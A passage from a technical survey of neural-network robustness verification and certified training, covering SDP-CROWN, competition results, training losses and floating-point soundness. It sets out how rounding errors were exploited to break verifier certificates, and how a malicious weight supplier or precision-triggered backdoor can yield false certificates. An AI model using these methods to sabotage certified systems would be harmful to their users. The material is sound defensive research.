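Maleki and Adibi suggest trying a linear verifier first and using the semidefinite one only where it fails. This is safe because one proof from any sound verifier is enough. In their MNIST example, the linear verifier certified 14% of the images, the semidefinite one 22%, and the two in sequence 36%. The sequence took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the semidefinite verifier alone. The upper limit on robust accuracy was 48%. If these figures are exact, the two verifiers certified entirely different images, which would be odd if one simply had tighter bounds. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to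 converge, so the comparison reflects the solver as much as the relaxation.

#### Making linear bounds work for the l2 ball

Semidefinite relaxations are most useful for l2 balls, where linear bounds do badly. CROWN builds its lines for a box, with a separate range for each unit. An l-infinity ball is already a box, but an l2 ball of radius ρ has to be enclosed in one. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest such box are √n·ρ from the centre, which is about 55ρ for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image.

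SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear bounds and uses a semidefinite argument to shrink the constant term, which is possible because the bounds have to hold only on the ball. Suppose the inputs of the two-unit network lie in a disc of radius 1. Each unit's input then ranges from −√2 to √2, and the usual upper line for each unit is 0.5z + 0.71. The two lines add up to x₁ + 1.41, so the upper bound on r₁ + r₂ is 2.41. The points (z₁, z₂) also form a disc, and on this disc SDP-CROWN can lower the constant from 1.41 to 1. This reduces the upper bound to 2, which is the true maximum.

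For n such units whose inputs fill an l2 ball of radius ρ around zero, the usual constant is nρ/2 and the new one is √n·ρ/2. With 100 units and a radius of 1, these are 50 and 5. Chiu and colleagues prove that √n is the largest factor by which their bound can improve on the usual one in this case. Their method adds only one parameter per layer, so it scales like bound propagation.

SDP-CROWN was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with 2.47 million weights and about 65,000 neurons, at an l2 radius of 8/255. With α-CROWN, the verified accuracy was 2.5%. Branch and bound raised it to only 5%, and adding cutting planes to 6%, at up to 289 seconds per image. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input, a crude method that takes almost no time, gave 47.5%. SDP-CROWN gave 63.5% in 73 seconds per image. The network had been trained to keep the stretch of each layer small, which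 favours the last two methods.

#### Ordinary networks

SDP-CROWN performs much worse on networks without such training. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, trace the problem to the shapes SDP-CROWN passes from layer to layer. A layer's weights turn a ball into a usually tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an axis-aligned one.

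Suppose a layer computes z₁ = 10x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 10x₁ − x₂ for inputs in a disc of radius 1. The outputs fill a thin ellipse along the diagonal, with semi-axes of 14.1 and 1.41. SDP-CROWN would enclose it in a disc of radius 14.1, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. The linear bounds then have to hold for many pairs (z₁, z₂) that no input can produce.

The 2026 method keeps the tilted shape by describing it as the previous layer's ellipsoid transformed by the weights. Doing this exactly would bring back a large semidefinite constraint, so the method uses a simpler condition that compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with the other entries in its row. This condition is stricter than the semidefinite constraint, so the bound stays valid. It is also quick to check for convolutional layers, where most entries are zero. The method also adjusts the slopes of the lines instead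 of taking them from α-CROWN.

The table gives verified accuracy under l2 attacks. The upper limit on that accuracy comes from PGD, and all the methods that use branch and bound had a time limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network and l2 radius | Upper limit | α-CROWN | β-CROWN (splits) | SDP-CROWN | 2026 method | 2026 method with splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for small stretch, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 6% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
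| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary small network, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

The MNIST result is the most striking, because the gap between proven accuracy and accuracy under attack is only two points on a network not trained for verification. On the last two networks, the gap is at least 14 points. The radii are also small. In the last row, an attacker can change one colour value by 32 levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values by about half a level each.

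### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020, on rented machines of equal cost. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the main track.

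A case consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit, and the time limits for one benchmark should total at most six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The main track had 467 networks and 3,373 cases. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 cases, or 93.8%. Vibecheck, which its two developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108.

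The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the benchmarks. Where the time limit is an average, it is the total time divided by the number of cases.

| Benchmark | Weights | Time limit per case | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
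| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1,200 s (average) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Networks trained for verification | not stated | 360 s (average) | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
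| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

The ACAS Xu row shows the progress since 2017. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on these 45 networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Its running times ranged from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases with a time limit of under two minutes per case.

The number of weights in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every case for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but fewer than two thirds of the cases for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 cases change only one pixel, which leaves few units undecided. The transformers have only two or three layers, but they multiply variables together, so the verifier needs linear bounds for products as well as for single-input functions. Another tool,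 ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. But the organisers scored ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect, and this benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof, because its designers removed the images for which PGD found an adversarial input.

Almost a third of the cases behind the headline 93.8% come from the two tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the share is 90.9%. The figure also counts refuted cases as solved, so it is not a certified accuracy. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN could already prove, so the shares there are lower than they would be on random images. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, including these three, and every team could tune its tool for each benchmark.

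One entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting, so its results give a rough measure of what splitting adds. It solved 46% of the cases, mostly by finding counterexamples, and produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

Hard cases still take a lot of computing time, even for networks whose training made proofs easier. To build that benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images. The worst case was a wide CIFAR-10 network at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 85.37% and a certified accuracy of 60.28%. The verifier left 14.33% of the images undecided for this network, so the network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. The undecided images used more than 16 days of computing time.

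## Training networks so that the bounds can prove them robust

Training largely determines whether a verifier can prove anything about a network. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) reports on a convolutional network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 86.76% of clean images correctly, and 73.98% under PGD with 100 steps and 100 restarts at an l-infinity radius of 2/255. With 300 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN certified only 1.5% of the first 1,000 test images.

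About 18% of the network's ReLUs were undecided, and attack training does nothing to reduce that number. The two-unit network from the last section shows why. Its margin is c − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and another network might have the margin c − ReLU(2x₁). If both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and c = 2.5, the lowest margin of either network is 0.5. Both networks have the same loss under an attack that finds the worst point, so attack training does not favor either one. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of −1.5 on the first margin and exactly 0.5 on the second, so it can certify only the second network.

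Han and Kim tested the role of undecided units by replacing some ReLUs in their network with straight lines, which need no relaxation. They chose units that were undecided for many inputs and had a strong effect on the next layer, then continued training on attacked images. The share of undecided units fell from 17.75% to 5.57%, and certified accuracy rose from 1.5% to 46.2%. Accuracy under PGD fell to 58.33%, so the network became less robust to attacks even though it was easier to certify, and clean accuracy fell to 74.31%. The method also does badly at larger radii, certifying 15.7% of images on a smaller network at 8/255, or 21.4% with an extra loss term that pushes the remaining units to be always on or always off.

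### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training rewards a network during training for being easy to verify. For each wrong class j, a bounding method computes a number mⱼ that the correct class's lead over class j can never fall below anywhere in the threat set. The trainer puts these numbers into the usual cross-entropy loss in place of the actual leads:

$$L_{\text{ver}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{-m_j}\Big)$$

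The loss rises as a lead shrinks, and no mⱼ is larger than the true lowest lead, so L_ver is never below the true worst-case loss. If L_ver is below log 2 (about 0.693), every mⱼ must be positive, and the training step has proved the network robust on that image. Because the mⱼ are functions of the weights, gradient descent can raise them by adjusting the weights to make the network more robust or the bound tighter.

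Wong and Kolter trained networks this way in 2018, using the dual bound described in the last section. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) repeated the method on MNIST at a radius of 0.2. Their small network had a clean error of 3.39%, and 13.80% of test images remained uncertified. They got slightly worse results with the faster version, which uses random projections, on networks small enough to train with either version.

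#### Interval bound propagation

In the same year, Gowal and colleagues computed the mⱼ with interval arithmetic, a method known as interval bound propagation (IBP). According to Melis and colleagues, an IBP training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, far less than a step of PGD training.

Interval training is unstable at the start. Suppose each unit in a new network adds up 100 inputs with weights randomly set to 0.1 or −0.1. The inputs partly cancel, so signals stay about the same size from layer to layer (√100 × 0.1 = 1). The interval widths add up regardless of sign, so they grow tenfold at each layer (100 × 0.1 = 10). Without ReLUs, seven layers would make the intervals ten million times wider, and the loss would be useless for guiding training.

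Gowal and colleagues therefore started with a radius of zero and raised it to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe it, the loss during this period is

$$\kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{ver}}$$

with κ falling from 1 to 0. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the process by starting from much smaller weights and adding a penalty that stabilises the early phase.

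#### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses interval bounds for the network's intermediate layers, where linear bounds take the most work to compute, and a single backward pass of CROWN for the output. Training uses a weighted average of the resulting bound and the plain interval bound, gradually shifting the weight to the interval bound. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the training loss remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss throughout.

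The methods give different lower bounds on the margin of the three-unit network from the last section. Its margin is c − ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1), where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs of the two units above. With c = 2.5, the true lowest margin is 1.5. The dual bound and full CROWN both give 0.5, CROWN-IBP gives 0.25, and plain intervals give −0.5.

### Losses that are no longer upper bounds

Two more recent methods also use an attack. SABR (Müller and colleagues, 2023) first runs PGD, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the point the attack found. The box's radius is a fraction τ of ε, and the trainer moves its centre inwards if necessary to keep the whole box inside the threat set. A smaller box leaves fewer units undecided, so the intervals stay much narrower.

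MTL-IBP (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) keeps the whole threat set but gives the interval loss a limited weight α:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

At α = 0 this is PGD training, and at α = 1 it is interval training. The best α can be very small. In a variant of this loss, Melis and colleagues used 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. A weight of 0.01 can still affect training because interval losses can be very large. If the interval lower bound on the margin is −50, the interval loss is about 50, and 1% of it adds 0.5 to the total.

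Either loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. Suppose the three-unit network's original input is (0, 0), where all small changes leave the margin at 2.5. The gradient there is zero, so PGD may stay at that point, although the margin falls to 1.5 at (1, 0). The table shows each loss for an attack that finds the worst point and for one that never leaves the original input. SABR's box has radius τ = 0.1, and α = 0.01.

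| Training loss | Attack finds the worst point | Attack stays at the original input |
|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| PGD | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Wong and Kolter's dual bound | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Interval bounds | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SABR | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The SABR and MTL-IBP losses exceed the true loss by the smallest margin when the attack is good. If the attack fails, they fall well below the true loss, so a low loss no longer proves anything about the training image.

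The certificate remains sound however the network was trained, because the verifier runs after training and checks the finished weights over the whole threat set. A misleading training loss can leave the network with low certified accuracy, but it can't produce a false proof.

The newer losses make verification harder. Kaulen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks with published settings for 2/255 and certified them with CROWN alone, without branch and bound. Interval training reached 53.21% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP 50.09% and SABR 46.29%. The published figures for MTL-IBP and SABR, 63.24% and 62.84%, come from verifiers that split undecided units. So a defender who can run only a quick check is better off with interval training, the oldest of the three methods, at least with these settings. Melis and colleagues spent about 7 hours training their 2/255 network and about 73 hours certifying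 it.

### Why looser bounds train better networks

Melis and colleagues report that, in practice, methods with tighter relaxations consistently do worse than interval training, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss. They cite two explanations from earlier work.

Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds are harder to optimise, partly because they can jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN, for example, usually bounds an undecided unit from below with a line of slope 1 if the unit's range extends further above zero than below, and slope 0 otherwise. Suppose a network's margin is ReLU(z) − 0.2z, and z ranges from −2 to just under 2. The slope is then 0, and the lower limit on the margin is about −0.4. If a small weight update moves the top of the range to just over 2, the slope becomes 1 and the limit drops to −1.6, although the network has barely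 changed. Interval bounds have no such switch and give about −0.4 in both cases.

Mao and colleagues found that interval training produces networks on which interval bounds are nearly exact, and that training with other bounds doesn't. The two networks at the start of this section suggest why. Replacing the two-unit network with c − ReLU(2x₁) raises the interval limit by 2 but the linear limit by only 1, so interval training pushes harder towards the easily verified network. The same pressure rules out useful features whose parts cancel, and Mao and colleagues note that too much of it worsens the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP reduce this pressure but don't remove it.

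Experiments by Kaulen and colleagues suggest that the paradox depends on the radius. At 2/255, after careful tuning, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for interval training. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy for interval training was about one point higher than for CROWN-IBP. The tuned settings fit this pattern. Keeping much of the CROWN bound until the end of training worked better at the smaller radius, while finishing on almost pure intervals was essential at the larger one. CROWN-IBP still uses intervals inside the network, so these experiments did not test fully linear bounds.

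### Distilling from a network trained on attacks

AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, starts from an ordinary PGD-trained network, the "teacher". A second network of the same design, the "student", then learns from the teacher's outputs:

1. Run PGD against the student to get an attacked image.
2. Compute how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean one, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.
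3. Compute the student's interval loss for the whole threat set.
4. Weight the divergence by 1 − α and the interval loss by α, add them, and update the student's weights.

The method is MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. Melis and colleagues argue that this makes the attack part of the loss smoother. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling however high the score of the correct class rises. If a teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another class 0.05, the loss is lowest when the correct class's score leads the other's by log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9, and a larger lead increases the loss.

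The method works best when the teacher was trained on attacked images but is given clean ones while the student trains. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy fell from 35.85% to 35.37% with an ordinary network as the teacher, and to 35.03% when the teacher was given the attacked image instead of the clean one. These differences are small, but the method is stable across training runs. Over three runs, its certified accuracy averaged 35.78% with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 35.05% and 0.90 for MTL-IBP.

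### Current results

Small differences in tuning can decide which method looks best. To make comparisons fairer, Mao, Balauca and Vechev in 2025 released CTBench, a library that trains all the main methods in the same code and searches for good settings for each, with up to 250 training runs. Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on CTBench and used its results for most rival methods. Kaulen and colleagues argue that CTBench's tuning favoured certified accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy.

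They point out that a single pair of clean and certified accuracies can't rank two methods. At 2/255, one of their SABR networks has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, and another has 80.15% and 64.44%, so neither is better on both. They therefore searched for each method's whole trade-off curve, the set of networks for which no other setting improves one accuracy without lowering the other. For each method and radius, an automatic search tried 300 settings, using CROWN to estimate certified accuracy quickly. α,β-CROWN then verified a selection of the best networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

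The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues list two settings for each retuned row, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. CC-DIST also uses a teacher, but it matches the network's internal features instead of its outputs. SortNet is a network with limited sensitivity, a type described at the end of this section.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
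|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, CTBench | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| Interval bounds, retuned | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP, CTBench | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
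| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

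At small radii, the newer methods are better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best of them have about nine points more certified accuracy than interval training and at least ten points more clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that earlier work had understated these gains because it had not tuned SABR and MTL-IBP well.

At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved since 2018. Interval training from that year, retuned, certifies 35.35% of images, and AD-CERT certifies 35.84%. The newer methods have clean accuracy a few percentage points higher, but this advantage shrinks when the full curves of clean against certified accuracy are compared. Interval training and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did best when certified accuracy was the priority.

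AD-CERT's lead is hard to judge. Kaulen and colleagues measured standard deviations of up to about 0.5 points between training runs and ignore smaller differences. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT is 0.54 and 0.57 points ahead of retuned MTL-IBP, barely above that threshold. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, retuned MTL-IBP certifies 2.48 points more than AD-CERT at almost the same clean accuracy. However, nobody has retuned AD-CERT in the same way, and it might improve too.

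Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT certifies up to 5.40 percentage points more than CC-DIST. They compared it with their own rerun of CC-DIST, which certified 59.80% at 2/255. The CC-DIST paper reports 64.60%, which would reduce the advantage to about half a point. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap.

All these figures are probably too high for new images, because researchers in this field commonly tune settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning, and the resulting curves were almost always worse. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer images, so it is an uncertain measure of how much test-set tuning inflates the results.

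The search may also have discarded some of its best settings for MTL-IBP at 2/255, because CROWN's quick estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with full verification. For the final interval-trained networks at 8/255, the two rankings were identical. The 0.33 correlation covers just ten networks, all of them already good, which makes a low value more likely.

Full verification takes much of the computing time, but shortening its time limit hardly affects comparisons. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 left the curves unchanged and reduced the verification time for SABR at 2/255 from 1,585 hours to 227. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of running verification longer to gain a few extra proofs.

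#### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the teachers and students, including the CIFAR-10 pair at 8/255 from the opening section. All the networks share a seven-layer design. The verifier did not prove any teacher robust on any image, but it was run on only ten images per teacher.

| Dataset and radius | Teacher: clean | Teacher: under attack | Student: clean | Student: under attack | Student: certified |
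|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The students' true robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns, which differ by at most 3.3 points. Compared with their teachers, the students lose 2 to 5.3 points of accuracy under attack, but up to 20 points of clean accuracy. At 2/255, the student's certified accuracy is only 7.3 points below the teacher's accuracy under attack.

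The gap to the strongest attack-trained networks is much wider. Their record, 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, is about twice the best certified accuracies in the table. But the record network is far larger, and networks of its kind were also trained on synthetic images, so the comparison overstates how much accuracy is lost to certified training itself.

### Weighting errors by their harm

The losses so far treat every wrong class alike, but some errors harm the defender more than others. A malicious program that passes as harmless does more damage than a harmless one that triggers an alarm. Zhang and Evans adapted Wong and Kolter's training method to such cases with a cost matrix C, whose entry Cⱼₖ is the harm done when an attacker makes an input of class j pass as class k. These are costs to the defender, unlike the attacker's costs in Kireev and colleagues' fraud detector.

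Their loss adds a second term to the clean loss. For an input of class j, it is

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{k} C_{jk}\, e^{-m_k}\Big)$$

where mₖ is the proved lower limit on the lead over class k. They average this term within each class and multiply it by a coefficient that they tune. Suppose an input has only one harmful wrong class, and the limit is −0.5. The term is 0.97 if the harm is 1, and 2.86 if it is 10. If the harm is zero, the term vanishes, and training makes no effort to rule out that error.

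The table compares this method with Wong and Kolter's training by the share of relevant test images for which the bound could not rule out a harmful error. The radius is 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Errors that count as harmful | Standard certified training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: a 4 read as a 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: any other digit read as a 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
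| MNIST: the ten pairs most open to attack | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| MNIST: any error on an even digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10: a frog read as a bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: an animal read as a vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |

The gain is largest when the cost matrix penalizes few types of error, because the network can devote its capacity to preventing those. Clean accuracy did not fall in these six tests. On CIFAR-10 the clean error fell from 31.80% to between 26% and 28%, but the baseline was trained without a separate loss on clean inputs, so the cost matrix may not be the cause.

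Zhang and Evans also tried graded costs, loosely based on a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. Misreading a digit as a larger one costs the square of the difference, so misreading a 1 as a 9 costs 64 and as a 2 costs 1. The average cost of the errors that the bound could not rule out fell from 2.245 to 0.947 per image, while the clean error rose from 3.39% to 3.47%.

Zhang and Evans say they invented these costs because toy image datasets have no obvious security stakes. The matrix also gives the same cost to every input of a class, so a fraud detector would treat small and large payments alike. The threat set is still an l-infinity ball, which ignores what each change costs the attacker. A defender could in principle account for both kinds of cost by computing the bounds over the weighted l1 ball of Kireev and colleagues.

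### Limited sensitivity and randomised smoothing

Some networks can be certified without bounding each unit separately, because their layers cannot enlarge a change to their input. LipSim, described in the section on perceptual distance, is one example, and SortNet applies the same idea to the l-infinity distance. In SortNet, if no pixel changes by more than ε, no class score changes by more than ε, so the margin can shrink by at most 2ε. At ε = 8/255, a single run of the network certifies any image with a margin above about 0.063. SortNet's 40.39% is the highest certified accuracy at that radius in the table above, but it does much worse than the newer ReLU methods at smaller radii. Melis and colleagues note that such networks have sparse, abrupt gradients, which makes them awkward to combine with other training methods.

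Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, works with almost any classifier. It classifies many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added and outputs the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top answer has probability p, which must be above one half, no change with an l2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, that length is about 0.32. The method scales to large networks because it uses only their answers, but it has to run the network many times per input. It also estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and it covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

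## What a robustness proof leaves uncovered in use

The certified accuracies in the last two sections do not account for the rounding in a deployed network's arithmetic, the unlabelled inputs it receives, or attackers who may make changes outside the norm ball.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, stores about seven significant digits. It can store every whole number up to 16,777,216, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore still gives 16,777,216, and (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0. Adding the same three numbers in a different order, as (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1, gives 1.

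A layer of a network can add up thousands of products, and the order of the additions, which can change the result, depends on the software and the chip. *TAO* (2025) reports that merged operations and changes in scheduling also make results vary on deployed systems, and that making them reproducible slows the system and takes engineering effort. Most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, ignore this variation and prove properties of the result computed in exact arithmetic.

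Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned the difference into an attack. Their target was the complete verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built, applied to small PGD-trained networks at l-infinity radii of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier can only just prove the network robust on it.
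2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball around the darkened image where the margin is lowest. This margin is barely above zero.
3. Change small patches of that point at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel at a time, and keep the changes that lower the margin the network actually computes.

If the two highest scores are around 10, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about a millionth apart, so rounding can easily reverse a margin smaller than that. Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the same network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a misclassified image inside the ball that the verifier had proved robust. The Winograd method, a fast way of computing convolutions that rounds more, accounted for 32 of the 82. The other 238 cases are weak evidence of safety, because a verifier timeout or a mismatch in arithmetic had left a margin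 too large for rounding to reverse.

Darkening the images puts them where the verifier is weakest, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test images. For each MNIST image, they searched for a nearby input that the network misclassified, then tested whether a verifier would certify the image at exactly that distance. For a small network with ordinary training, a mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images.

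Some of these violations may come from rounding in the measured distance rather than in the proof. For linear classifiers, Jin and colleagues also ran a stricter test that counted an attack only if its true length was certain to lie within the radius. The highest success rate on any pair of digits fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. A sound certificate would allow no successful attacks, so the certificates were still unsound.

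#### How much rounding matters

The danger from rounding depends largely on who supplies the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that does its own calculations in exact arithmetic. It certifies an input if the margin exceeds Lε, where L is a proven limit on how fast the margin can change. L usually overestimates the true rate, so the check has some slack that might have been enough to offset the network's rounding errors.

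Murray found false certificates caused by rounding for all three networks tested, but only at l2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none. Rounding therefore probably changes few of the published certified accuracies for honestly trained networks.

Murray then acted as a malicious supplier, adding 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But near a million, single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the scores pick up large rounding errors that the cancellation does not remove. Clean accuracy went from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently.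 The same change produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, 7.9% of those issued.

The machine a network runs on can also trigger a backdoor. Murray reports that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), planted backdoors that respond to the order of additions or the precision of the arithmetic. This is possible because a network can compute the three-number sum above as 0 on the machine where someone tests it and as 1 on the machine where it is deployed.

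#### Repairs

The simplest repair is to certify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.0999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the rounding error is smaller than the difference between the two radii. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that has adversarial inputs within the computed radius even after 0.1 is subtracted from it.

A sounder method is outward rounding, in which the verifier keeps an interval for every number and rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Adding the three numbers in the first order then gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both possible answers. When Jin and colleagues used this method to compute the radius for random linear classifiers, the success rate of their attack fell to 0%.

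But outward rounding covers only the calculation the verifier performs. In the second order, no step needs rounding, so the interval contains only 1, which is the exact sum but excludes the 0 that a program using the first order would compute. A proof about a deployed network therefore has to account for the order and precision of the deployed program's calculations. Jia and Rinard ask developers of verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

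Another option is to make the network's arithmetic exact. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, every product of an activation and a weight is a multiple of 1/256, and so is every sum of these products. If the implementation's error is always below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact result on any machine. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

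Murray keeps the ordinary network and adds a term to the check. An input passes only if

$$\text{margin} > L\varepsilon + E$$

where E limits the effect of rounding on the margins at the input and everywhere in the ball around it. With L = 1, ε = 0.3 and E = 0.05, the margin has to exceed 0.35 instead of 0.3. On the sabotaged networks E is so large that the new check certifies nothing, which is the safe answer.

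The table shows the share of test inputs that pass in single precision. The last column uses a second run in double precision to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case. HIGGS is a two-class particle-physics task with 28 features.

| Dataset | l2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding covered | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
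| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

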